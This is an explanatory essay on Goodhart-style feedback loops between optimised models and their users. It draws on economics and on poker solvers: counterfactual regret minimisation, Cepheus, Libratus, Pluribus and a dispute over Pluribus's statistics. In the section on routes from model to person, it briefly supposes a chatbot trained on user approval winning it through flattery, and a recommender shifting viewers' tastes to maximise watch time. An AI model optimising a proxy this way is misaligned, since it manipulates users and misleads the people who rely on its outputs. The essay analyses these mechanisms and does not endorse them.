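# How Optimised Models Change the People Who Use Them: Goodhart Feedback Loops from Poker Solvers to Chatbots

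## How a model and its users come to change each other

Many serious poker players study with solvers, programs that compute an approximate equilibrium strategy (roughly, one that no opponent can take advantage of) for a simplified version of a poker situation. A player compares her decisions with the solver's, works on the differences, and gradually comes to play more like it. Her opponents do the same. How much she can win by knowing the solver's answers therefore depends on how many of her opponents know them too.

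In a feedback loop, a model changes people's behaviour, and the changed behaviour alters the model's data, accuracy or usefulness. Such loops can form around school league tables, credit scores, video recommendations and chatbots. They do not all work the same way, and some do people good.

### The loop in four steps

The loop starts when somebody chooses a proxy, a measurable quantity to optimise in place of people's actual goal. Poker players want to win money, but their winnings depend on opponents whose habits nobody has written down. Solvers instead use exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could win against a given strategy, because a computer can calculate it. The solver then searches for a strategy with as little exploitability as possible. People adjust by memorising the solver's answers, picking up its general style, or learning to expect that style from others.

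In the last step, people's adjusted behaviour affects the model, which can happen in two ways. Sometimes the behaviour changes what the proxy measures. Pupils who have drilled for a particular test may score well on it without knowing more of the subject, which makes the score a weaker measure of their knowledge. In other cases the proxy stays the same but the model's value changes. In poker, exploitability is calculated against an imaginary perfect opponent, so it is the same however real people play, but the money a player can make from a low-exploitability strategy depends on the mistakes other people still make.

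The cycle can take years or minutes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe a crowd leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation system predicts that a small country road will be faster, many drivers take it, and the country road jams. The prediction may have been right when the system made it, and it would have stayed right if only a few drivers had followed it. Many such feedback loops form only when a model has enough users.

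### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Economists and social scientists described parts of this loop in the 1970s. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many began to steer the quantity of money instead. There are several ways to measure money, and each country chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed them in any case, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

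At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his own account, an encyclopaedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. One explanation for the collapse, which McIntyre (2000) quotes from a British reference book, is that financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset. If the authorities restrict one kind of money, business can move to another that they don't count.

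The popular wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its now familiar form in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is easier to remember than Goodhart's but claims much more, because it covers any single measure and allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities.

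Campbell's law is harsher still, because it says that the activity being measured gets worse along with the measure. The American psychologist Donald Campbell set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), an earlier version of which he had presented in Hungary in 1974. The more heavily decision-makers rely on a social statistic, he argued, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples concerns police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the researcher who documented the practice believed that many of these confessions were false. In another example, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils'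 gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that achievement tests might be good indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

Nobody needs to cheat in the version due to the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists of the period described the economy with equations, estimated the coefficients from past data, and then simulated a new policy while holding the coefficients fixed. Lucas objected that the coefficients summarise people's decisions, and that people decide partly in the light of the policy they expect. One of his examples concerns inflation and output. Suppose that firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they had expected:

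output = trend + *a* × (inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation stays constant, so does expected inflation, and an economist will find in the data that higher inflation reliably goes with higher output. Suppose a government uses this trade-off and raises inflation permanently. Once people understand the new policy, expected inflation rises by the same amount, the bracket averages zero again, and the extra output disappears.

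The original estimate in this example correctly described how people behaved under the old policy. Lucas traced the problem to the difference between the true structure before the policy change and the true structure after it. He concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict what will happen when somebody acts on it, a point that applies well beyond economics. He still thought economists had some chance of estimating how behaviour varies with a rule if the government announces the rule and the public understands it. Machine-learning researchers now study a closely related problem called performative prediction.

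Writers often conflate the three ideas, and Goodhart himself wrote that his law "encapsulates the core of the Lucas critique". He thought his law was broader in one respect, because it also covers the behaviour of the authority that sets the target. The authority wants to be seen to meet the target, so it may change its own behaviour or ignore manipulation by the people it regulates. Lucas's argument is about how the public behaves, and it can hold even when everybody is better informed and no worse off.

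### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from a goal

These statements leave the mechanism mostly unexplained. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal *G*, can observe only a proxy *M*, and accepts only states of the world in which *M* exceeds some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest case. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, *M* = *G* + noise, so anyone who selects for a high *M* also selects for high noise. A university that admits the top scorers in a single exam will admit some people who just had a good day. If ability and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, candidates who score 20 points above average are, on average, 10 points above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It may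 also have affected Goodhart's central banks. A bank that picks the measure of money with the steadiest record picks partly for luck, and would probably have seen that record deteriorate somewhat even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how common very large discrepancies are. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, a condition that its popular wording omits.

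In extremal Goodhart, the relationship holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a link between measured wind speed and storm damage that holds on most days can fail in a hurricane. Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's action changes the relationship. For example, someone might use a map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then build so many in one place that they change the wind. As in Lucas's example, the map could have been entirely accurate before the windmills were built.

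Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. The standard example is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed". In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them and claim the reward, which led to more cobras than before. Campbell's police departments also belong in this category.

The regulator's goal stays the same in all four variants. Weather alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, and only the adversarial variant has a population that responds. An incentive can change what that population wants, as when the cobra breeders acquired an interest in dead cobras, but the regulator still wants fewer snakes. Because that goal is fixed, we can in principle say how far the proxy has drifted from it.

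The loops around solvers, rankings and chatbots are harder to describe in these terms, partly because people respond to a model even when they have no wish to game it. Kehrenberg and colleagues make this point about the drivers leaving the concert, and for that reason they resist treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law. The user's goal may also change. A runner might buy a watch to get fitter and after a year care mainly about the figure on its display, a shift the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. The proxy fits her present goal perfectly but may fit her original one badly, and measuring the gap between proxy and goal cannot settle which goal to judge it by.

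### Three routes from the model to the person

People may imitate a model, treating its output as an example of how to act, without needing a reward for matching it. Poker players do this when they study solvers, and drivers do something similar when they follow a navigation system's advice. To detect imitation, an observer can compare what people do with what the model recommends, before and after they had access to it.

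A model may also score people, who then change whatever the score depends on. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family who discover that an admissions model uses the number of books in the home to predict a student's success, and so buy more books. Scores can also change people who make no such effort, because others act on the scores. If a bank's model rates a customer as likely to default, the bank may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

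Finally, training itself can lead a model to change its users. Suppose a company trains a recommender system to increase the hours that people spend watching. The system can do this by finding what a viewer already likes or by shifting her towards things that keep her watching longer. If the reward counts only hours, training will favour whichever works. No engineer has to intend the shift. A chatbot trained to win users' approval could also change them, since a user may approve of an answer because it was accurate or because it was flattering.

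A single product can involve more than one route. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might pick up its phrasing while her ratings help to train its successor. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because evidence for one is not evidence for another. A study showing that poker players have moved towards solver play, for example, would not be evidence about whether video recommendations change what viewers want.

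A model can change people for the better, so evidence of change is not evidence of harm. Some school districts in the United States predict which high-school students are unlikely to graduate and then spend extra resources on them, an example Kehrenberg and colleagues take from earlier work. If the help succeeds, students graduate whom the model had expected to drop out. This makes the forecasts look worse, but the students are better off, as the districts intended. A poker player who learns from a solver may likewise become a better player. She may not become richer, though, because one player's winnings are another's losses. If everyone at the table improves by the same amount, they are still dividing the same money, less any fee the house takes.

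## What a poker solver computes and what it leaves out

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player receives two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up in three stages: three cards, then one, then one more. The players bet before the first stage and after each stage. On her turn, a player can fold (give up the hand and any money she has put in), call (match the current bet) or raise (increase it). If nobody has bet in that round, she can check, which passes the turn without putting in money. All the money goes into a common pot. If everybody else folds, the last player takes the pot without showing her cards. Otherwise the best five-card hand wins it.

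A weak hand can therefore win if a bet, called a bluff, persuades everyone else to fold. Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who helped build several of the strongest poker programs, told the magazine Communications of the ACM that bluffing is "a mathematical phenomenon that automatically emerges" from the algorithms. Many people think of bluffing as psychology instead.

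### Why two players are a special case

In game theory, a strategy is a plan that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player could face. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing theirs while the others keep theirs the same. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

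Suppose Alice and Bob play poker with no house fee, so that whatever one wins the other loses. Game theorists call this a two-player zero-sum game. If both play an equilibrium, Bob cannot gain by changing his strategy, so no change he makes can leave Alice worse off. She could therefore work out her half of the equilibrium in advance, play it against a stranger, and expect at least to break even in the long run, provided that they take turns in the better seat. In rock-paper-scissors she could expect only to break even, but in poker it is hard even to tie against an equilibrium strategy, so a typical opponent will lose money to her through his own mistakes.

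This argument fails when Carol joins the game. Bob can now make a mistake that costs both him and Alice money, which Carol wins. He still cannot gain by deviating from the equilibrium, but he can hurt Alice by doing so.

A game may also have several equilibria, and strategies taken from different ones may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different one and takes her own place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

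### One bet, worked through

Suppose Alice and Bob have one round of betting left, and the pot holds 100. Alice can bet 100 or check, and if she bets, Bob can call or fold. Alice is equally likely to hold a strong hand, which always beats Bob's, or a weak hand, which always loses to it. Bob does not know which she has.

If Alice bet only her strong hands, Bob could fold every time and she would never get paid for them. So she needs to bluff sometimes. Suppose that a third of her bets are bluffs. When Bob folds, she wins the 100 in the pot. When he calls, she wins 200 (the pot and his call) two times in three, and loses her own 100 one time in three:

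(2/3 × 200) − (1/3 × 100) = 100

She earns 100 per bet whatever Bob does. Bob can protect himself similarly by calling half the time. A bluff then wins 100 half the time and loses 100 half the time, so it earns nothing on average, the same as checking a weak hand and losing. Neither player can now gain by changing strategy, so they are in equilibrium. Alice bets all her strong hands and half her weak ones.

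The right frequencies depend on the size of the bet. If Alice bets *B* into a pot *P*, bluffs should make up *B*/(*P* + 2*B*) of her bets, and Bob should call with probability *P*/(*P* + *B*). If she bets only 50 into the pot of 100, a quarter of her bets should be bluffs, and Bob should call two-thirds of the time.

Real opponents do not always call at the right frequency. Below are Alice's average earnings per hand from three strategies against four versions of Bob. In all three strategies, she bets 100 with every strong hand.

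| Alice's strategy | Bob always folds | Bob calls 30% of the time | Bob calls half the time | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs with half her weak hands (equilibrium) | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Bluffs with all her weak hands | 100 | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Never bluffs | 50 | 65 | 75 | 100 |

The first strategy has an exploitability of 0, measured from the equilibrium value of 75. Each of the others earns 50 at worst, so its exploitability is 25. A solver that minimises exploitability will therefore choose the first. But Alice can earn more by always bluffing if Bob folds too often, or by never bluffing if he calls too often. Poker players call this exploitative play. It is risky because if Bob notices that Alice always bluffs, he can call every time and cut her earnings to 50.

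The example exaggerates how much the equilibrium strategy misses. Here it gains nothing from Bob's mistakes, but in full poker it profits from many of an opponent's mistakes. It still misses opportunities that an exploitative player could take. Sandholm acknowledged this to Communications of the ACM, saying that programs which do not exploit their opponents are perhaps not winning as much as they could, especially from weak players.

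### How self-play finds the right mix

Alice's problem is small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, programmers mostly use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that every competitive hold'em program from at least the previous six years had used some version of it.

The program begins with a strategy that chooses actions at random, and it plays hands against a copy of itself. After each hand, it goes back over one player's decisions and calculates how much every other available action would have earned, taking into account the later decisions each action would have led to. It can do this because it has both players' strategies. An action's regret is what it would have earned minus what the current strategy earned on average in the same spot. For each decision, the program keeps a running total of each action's regret.

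The program then updates the strategy. In the standard version, it chooses only among actions with positive total regret, in proportion to those totals. If the totals at some decision are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −20 for folding, then on the next iteration the program will raise three-quarters of the time, call a quarter of the time and never fold. It repeats the whole process many times.

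In Alice and Bob's game, Alice starts with a random strategy, betting half of her strong hands and half of her weak ones. Half of her bets are bluffs, so a call earns Bob 50 on average while a fold earns him nothing. His regret for not calling builds up, so he calls more. Alice's bluffs now lose money, so she stops bluffing. Bob's calls then lose money, and he goes back to folding, which makes bluffing profitable again.

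The two strategies may keep changing in response to each other like this for a long time, but their averages over all the rounds settle down. CFR guarantees that each player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so after many rounds neither player could have done much better by playing any single strategy throughout against the other's average strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means the two average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. With more players the regrets still shrink, but the averages need not approach an equilibrium.

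CFR uses no records of human play. However much people change their game after studying a solver, they do not contaminate its data.

### Cepheus and the price of being unbeatable

Heads-up limit hold'em was the first competitively played form of poker to be "essentially" solved with this method. It has two players ("heads-up"), and the rules fix the bet sizes and the number of raises ("limit"). *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported the result, which came from a program called Cepheus. The game has about 319 trillion decision points, and the computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. Cepheus ran 1,579 rounds of a faster variant of CFR that never lets an action's total regret fall below zero, so the program can quickly return to an action that once looked bad if it becomes useful. The textbook method keeps the average strategy,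 but Bowling and colleagues kept the final one after measuring that the average was more exploitable.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet that sets the stakes, so in a game with a $100 big blind, 1 mbb is ten cents a hand. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb. To decide whether this was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. After these 61 million hands, Cepheus would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead by luck.

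In an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) tested how well exploitability predicts results by matching Cepheus against older programs whose exploitability they could calculate. A 2009 program called Hyperborean had an exploitability of 441 mbb but lost only 19 mbb to Cepheus. The 2008 version, with a much lower exploitability of 267, lost slightly more. Two later programs with exploitabilities of 106 and 37 lost 8 and 9 mbb respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. Cepheus does not look for an opponent's particular weaknesses, so a program can have large ones without losing much to it. For the same reason, a player who judges her play only by results may not find out how exploitable she is.

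Cepheus also played more than 3.5 million hands against website visitors and won at a rate of 170 mbb. Most visitors left without finishing a single 100-hand match, so this figure probably reflects weak or careless play. Bowling and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who had played at least 500 hands, ranking them on half of their hands and measuring results on the other half. Cepheus still won 87 mbb against the best fifth, while a professional hopes to win about 50 from a weaker opponent. An equilibrium strategy can therefore make good money when other people make mistakes. The experiment did not measure how much more an exploitative program would have won from the same visitors.

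Paterson and Sanders (2025) argue in *Playing the Player*, a company white paper, that exploitation is the better approach. Their program, Patrick, played 64,267 hands of online poker for stakes of one and two cents in early 2023. It won 138 mbb per hand before the site's fee, 30 after the fee, and 37 after a partial refund of the fee, while the average player in the same games lost 130. These figures are the company's own, and no equilibrium program played in the same games. They therefore show that an exploitative program can win at very low stakes, but not that it wins more than an equilibrium program would have.

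The usual exploitability calculation also omits the fee. In Patrick's results, the fee took 108 mbb per hand, more than three-quarters of what the program won from other players. A game with a fee is not zero-sum between the players, and two people who play the fee-free equilibrium perfectly will both lose money.

### The game inside the solver

Serious players rarely play limit hold'em any more. In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to all her chips, and the two-player version has roughly 10^161 possible situations. That is too many for any computer to go through even once, so programmers solve a smaller game that allows only a few bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical. The resulting strategy may be almost unexploitable in the smaller game but highly exploitable in the real one.

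*A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (Sonawane and Chheda, 2024) describes an early program, Tartanian, that could open a betting round only by checking, betting half the pot, betting the whole pot or going all in. Its developers had to decide what it should do when an opponent bet some other amount, such as three-quarters of the pot. They first tried rounding the bet to the nearest permitted size, but found that opponents could exploit this by choosing bets that would be rounded in their favour. Commercial solvers have a similar difficulty. QuintAce, which makes its own poker software, quotes the content lead of GTO Wizard, a leading seller of solver-based study tools, as saying that users of classic solvers must specify which bet sizes to allow, and that choosing them is the central problem.

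A solver that starts in the middle of a hand also needs as input the cards each player might hold at that point and the probability of each holding. In the example above, Alice had a strong hand half the time. If she had one three-quarters of the time, she could bet every hand and only a quarter of her bets would be bluffs, so Bob should fold every time instead of half the time. The solver's answer is correct for the hands and probabilities someone entered, but a real opponent's may be different.

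These simplifications may cause large losses. QuintAce reports an experiment in which Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested leading no-limit programs from 2014 and 2016 against a simple opponent designed to exploit them. Although the programs had very nearly solved their simplified games, they lost at least 407 to 721 mbb per hand, and more than 3,800 when the opponent could use slightly more actions. A player who folds every hand in a two-player game loses about 750. This is only weak evidence about the tools players use today, because the programs are old and QuintAce has a commercial interest in criticising rival products. QuintAce also claims that no seller has published a comparable measurement for a current commercial no-limit solver.

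Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built, reduced the problem by solving parts of the game in finer detail as they came up during play. In 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four professionals, who competed for a share of $200,000. It beat them "with very high statistical significance", Sandholm told Communications of the ACM. The professionals had many thousands of hands to look for a weakness but found none that prevented their defeat. This is good evidence that Libratus was the stronger player, but it does not measure how exploitable the program was in the full game.

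### Six players and a disputed win

Brown and Sandholm then built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit hold'em. With that many players, an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average, so instead of seeking an equilibrium, they aimed for a program that beats strong humans in practice. Pluribus first computed a rough strategy for the whole game by self-play, which took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. During play it searched for a better strategy for the current situation, considering between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. It did not adapt to its opponents' habits.

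In the main experiment, 13 professionals played 10,000 hands against Pluribus over 12 days, five at a time. Brown and Sandholm reported that the program won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. Facebook, which took part in the project, said that if each chip had been worth a dollar, Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand and $1,000 an hour against five humans.

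Pluribus lost chips overall in the main experiment, as Paterson and Sanders found when they plotted the published hands. They call the claimed win "contentious" because it depends on AIVAT, a statistical adjustment for luck. They say AIVAT ignores financial profit and measures how closely Pluribus kept to a more perfect version of its own strategy, so if they were right, the program would have been judged by its own standard.

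*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) instead starts from the money won or lost and corrects for chance. Suppose Pluribus receives a pair of aces, which a table of estimated values lists as worth three big blinds more than an average hand. AIVAT subtracts three big blinds from the result. When the cards are bad, it adds to the result. These corrections average zero over all possible deals, even if the table's estimates are poor, so they don't change the expected score. More accurate estimates remove more of the noise. AIVAT also corrects for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, and averages over the other private cards the program might have held while betting in the same way. In Burch and colleagues' tests on two-player no-limit hold'em, it cut the number of hands needed for a firm conclusion by more than a factor of ten.

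Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, acknowledge that Pluribus finished with a "negative payoff overall" but maintain that the 2019 results were correct. Sandholm is defending his own program, but the paper also exposes a weakness in the method. The proof that the corrections average zero assumes that somebody fixed the table of values before seeing the results. When Kim and Sandholm fitted the values to the Pluribus hands afterwards, they could make all 14 players, Pluribus included, appear to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. They could also produce apparently overwhelming statistical evidence that a player had won, or that the same player had lost. They do not suggest that this happened in 2019, but they could not rerun the full adjustment because the probabilities with which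 Pluribus chose its actions are not known. They used a simpler version that corrects only for the cards.

The raw loss is weak evidence against Pluribus, since luck affects results more than skill does over only 10,000 hands. In 2015 four professionals finished $732,713 ahead of an earlier program, Claudico, after 80,000 hands, and Spice and Watts reported for Carnegie Mellon that even this lead was not statistically significant. Paterson and Sanders themselves say that 10,000 hands are too few to draw a reliable conclusion. As a rough calculation, if AIVAT reduced the hands needed by a factor of ten, the standard error without it would have been about 80 mbb. A program that truly wins 48 mbb would then show a loss over 10,000 hands more than a quarter of the time.

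The adjusted win is better evidence, but it is not overwhelming. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which looks only for a win, and found a probability of 0.028 that a program with no real advantage would do so well. A two-tailed test, which also allows for a loss, would double this to 0.056, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. The second experiment gives similar evidence. The developers later added a third professional, Linus Loeliger, whom many considered the best in the world at this form of poker. According to their statement, which gwern reproduces in the discussion thread *Pluribus*, he lost only 5 mbb per hand over 5,000 hands, with a standard error of 10, which is a statistical tie.

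Even a decisive win at six-player hold'em would be little evidence about games where many players stay in the hand. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reasoning* that most players fold in the first round of betting, so a large share of six-player hands soon have only two players left. A solver's two-player analysis is therefore more useful at a full table than the theory alone would suggest, although the first round, when players decide whether to fold, still involves everyone.

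## How solver study changed poker players

Poker players used computers long before they had solvers. Phil Galfond, a professional who began his career before solvers, recalls in *Don’t Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)* (2023) that he learned with calculators that gave a hand's chance of winning. A later program let players work out certain situations manually, but this was so slow that he never used it. Otherwise, players guessed based on books and experience.

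Many online players also ran software that tracked their opponents. Max Chiswick, who played online professionally for about five years, told Patrick McKenzie in *AI, poker, and mind games, with Max Chiswick* that the software showed figures beside each opponent's name, such as the percentage of hands that person chose to play. Players could spot a reckless opponent this way, but they had no reliable standard of correct play for judging anyone, including themselves.

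### From hired experts to training sites

Some players paid heavily for help developing software to find perfect play. A former member of the University of Alberta group that built Cepheus told Keith Romer that he had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars from this work and from advising programmers who were building poker bots. New Savanna's *It seems that AI has solved poker* (2022) quotes Romer's account from the New York Times Magazine.

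In 2015, the year the group announced Cepheus, a Polish programmer and former online player, Piotrek Lopusiewicz, began selling PioSOLVER for $249. It approximated solutions for no-limit hold'em on a powerful home computer. This put the method within reach of ordinary serious players, though *How Poker Solvers Evolved* (Brzozowski, 2025) points out that PioSOLVER wasn't the first solver. That August, an early buyer, florianm1 (2015), asked other owners in the forum thread *pioSOLVER* how they worked with it.

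Chiswick said that in the early years some players rented servers to run large calculations and compiled the results into spreadsheets. Websites such as GTO Wizard later made this much easier by providing ready-made solutions online, but these only covered situations that somebody had solved in advance. According to Card Player's *Man vs. Machine*, GTO Wizard AI, released in mid-2023, let players set their own chip counts and ranges (the hands each player might hold) without waiting hours for an answer.

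By September 2026 some products also assessed users' play. Poker Academy's *Practice* describes a trainer in which the user plays whole hands against a solver's strategy. The program grades every decision, estimates how much each mistake cost, and keeps a record over 7, 30 or 90 days.

### What players do with the answers

An excerpt in Slashdot's *How AI Conquered Poker* describes Romer watching Jason Koon, who has won more than $30 million in live tournaments, study a hand at home. Koon entered the players' chip stacks and ranges, then a random flop (the first three shared cards). PioSOLVER showed a 13-by-13 grid of all the hands one player could hold, with a strategy for each. The strategy for an ace and a queen of different suits was to check 39% of the time, bet 30% of the pot 51% of the time, and bet 70% of the pot the remaining 10%.

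That is the answer for one hand on one flop, and a different card can change it completely. In Galfond's example, the fourth shared card is either a five or a six of the same suit. The solver might bet a quarter of the pot 90% of the time on the five, but three-quarters of the pot only 20% of the time on the six, although the two situations look much the same to a person. When Romer suggested to Koon that studying must be like endlessly rereading a 10,000-page book, Koon corrected the figure to 100,000.

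Solvers also give no reasons. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) calls them "silent oracles" because they produce exact frequencies without a usable explanation. A chatbot can supply explanations, but they may be of little use. In GTO Wizard's own benchmark, which the paper cites, GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb per hand to the company's program, while folding every hand would have lost about 750. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result may not hold for newer models.

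Players therefore look for rules of thumb. Scientific American interviewed several players, including Liv Boeree, a former professional and World Series of Poker champion, for *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*. The article reports that professionals memorise the solver's recommendations for simple, common situations and draw more general lessons from the rest. Players can find these lessons by comparing many solutions at once. Poker Academy, for example, sells reports that cover a single opening situation across 184 flops.

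Ganzfried and Chiswick tried to extract a rule using machine learning in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019). They started from the minimum defence frequency, a formula that many strong players already used. It is Bob's calling frequency from the previous section, *P*/(*P* + *B*), or 50% for a pot-sized bet. The formula ignores the possibility that the bettor's hands are better; if Alice always had the best hand, for example, Bob should never call.

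The researchers therefore added a second quantity, range advantage, which is the probability that the bettor holds the better hand, with ties counting as half. They generated 100,000 small games with random ranges for each of three bet sizes, solved them all, and looked for a formula that predicted how often the second player should call. This version is simple enough to use at the table:

calling frequency = minimum defence frequency − ½ × range advantage + ¼

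The player uses the result or the minimum defence frequency, whichever is lower. In Alice and Bob's game, Alice has the better hand half the time, so the formula gives 50%, which is correct. If she had the better hand 70% of the time, it would give 40%. Across all the games, the new rule reduced the typical error from about 9 percentage points to about 6.

A rule like this leaves out a lot. When Alice has a strong hand three-quarters of the time, Bob should always fold to a pot-sized bet, but under the formula he calls 37.5% of the time. The games Ganzfried and Chiswick solved were also much simpler than hold'em, with ten card values, one round of betting and no raises. A player who studies solvers this way learns a strategy that resembles the solver's but has mistakes of its own.

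### The habits that changed

Galfond considers bet sizing the biggest change. He writes that players have become used to making many small bets and more comfortable with overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Chiswick recalled that when he played, bets of 50% to 75% of the pot were extremely common and people did not overbet. He credited programs such as Libratus with popularising overbets, though Galfond names one professional, Prahlad Friedman, who was making them before they became common. Koon now bets anywhere from a tenth of the pot to two or three times the pot.

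Players have also changed their minds about betting into the player who bet or raised last in the previous round. Suppose Bob raises before the flop and Alice just calls. Traditionally, Alice would check the flop and wait for Bob to act. If she bets first instead, poker players call it a "donk bet", because they used to regard it as an amateur's mistake. Scientific American reports that computers use the play successfully. Newser's *A.I. Has Changed Poker, and Maybe Killed Its 'Soul'* (2022), summarising Romer, reports more generally that moves which would once have marked a player as weak now suggest that she has studied with a solver.

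Leading was not necessarily a mistake in principle, however. In Card Player's *Shifts In Poker Strategy With Jonathan Tamayo*, Tamayo, a longtime professional, reviewed a 2010 tournament hand in which a player led into the raiser. He thought this was a poor play at the time because many opponents bet every flop after raising, so it was better to check and let them bluff. Raisers now check more often, he said, so leading has become reasonable.

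The evidence for wider ranges, meaning that players enter the pot with more kinds of hand, comes partly from poker programs, which play a wider variety of hands than human experts in some situations, according to Scientific American. Tamayo similarly advises a player who has posted the big blind and faces a small raise to call with nearly any two cards of the same suit, even a nine and a three.

Deliberate randomising is harder to document, because the evidence shows what players study but not how closely they follow the percentages at the table. Good players knew before solvers that they had to mix bluffs with strong hands. Solvers added exact frequencies, as in Koon's ace-queen example, and identified which hands make the best bluffs.

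### Why other people's mistakes become less valuable

Suppose Alice again bets 100 into a pot of 100, and her opponents call only 40% of the time. A bluff wins the pot six times in ten and loses her bet four times in ten:

(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 100) = 20

Because she knows about her opponents' mistake, she should bluff with every weak hand. In the game from the previous section, this would earn her an average of 80 per hand, compared with 75 from the equilibrium strategy.

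Now suppose the opponents start studying. The average bluff gains only 10 once half of them have learned to call 50% of the time, and nothing once all of them have. If they overcorrect and call 60% of the time, the average bluff loses 20, and Alice loses money by relying on out-of-date knowledge.

As more players learn from solvers, knowing the old population's mistakes becomes less valuable. Players who haven't learned also face tougher opponents, because learning to call half the time helps a player recognise people who don't. Boeree told Scientific American that a player who tried high-stakes games against the best without using solvers would get "eaten alive". She said that some players rejected solvers altogether and that most of them got left behind.

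Something similar happened with the minimum raise, the smallest raise the rules allow. Tamayo recalls that good players began using it before the flop around 2010, although nobody really knew why it worked. It worked because opponents folded too often. They should have called more, since a smaller raise is cheaper to call. The play "worked a lot better then, than it does now", he said. This cycle began about five years before PioSOLVER went on sale. Solvers may have sped up the learning, but players were already finding and correcting one another's mistakes without them.

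Exploitative play can still be very profitable against people who make mistakes, and its value has fallen mostly in high-stakes games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that adapts to its opponents using a record of their earlier hands. In simulations, it earned roughly twice as much per hand with the record as without it. Romer reported that tactics in most lower-stakes games still looked much as they had before solvers, but that at the top level the best players' advantage over good ones had narrowed considerably.

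Some companies now sell data on common mistakes. Maxploit's *GTO Deviations* advertises a tool that compares how people play, based on millions of hands, with a solver's strategy in the same situations. A user can see where most players fold too much. If enough people bought such a tool and acted on it, their opponents would have a reason to stop over-folding, and the data would need updating.

### Testimony and hand records

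Most of this evidence is testimony from successful professionals. They know the game well, and several of them independently describe the same change in bet sizes. But people who stopped playing because solver study did not help them are less likely to give interviews. Koon calls himself "a pretty mediocre player pre-solver" and says he improved rapidly once he began using a solver. The solver may be the reason, but he also had years of experience by then, and he cannot know how he would have done without a solver.

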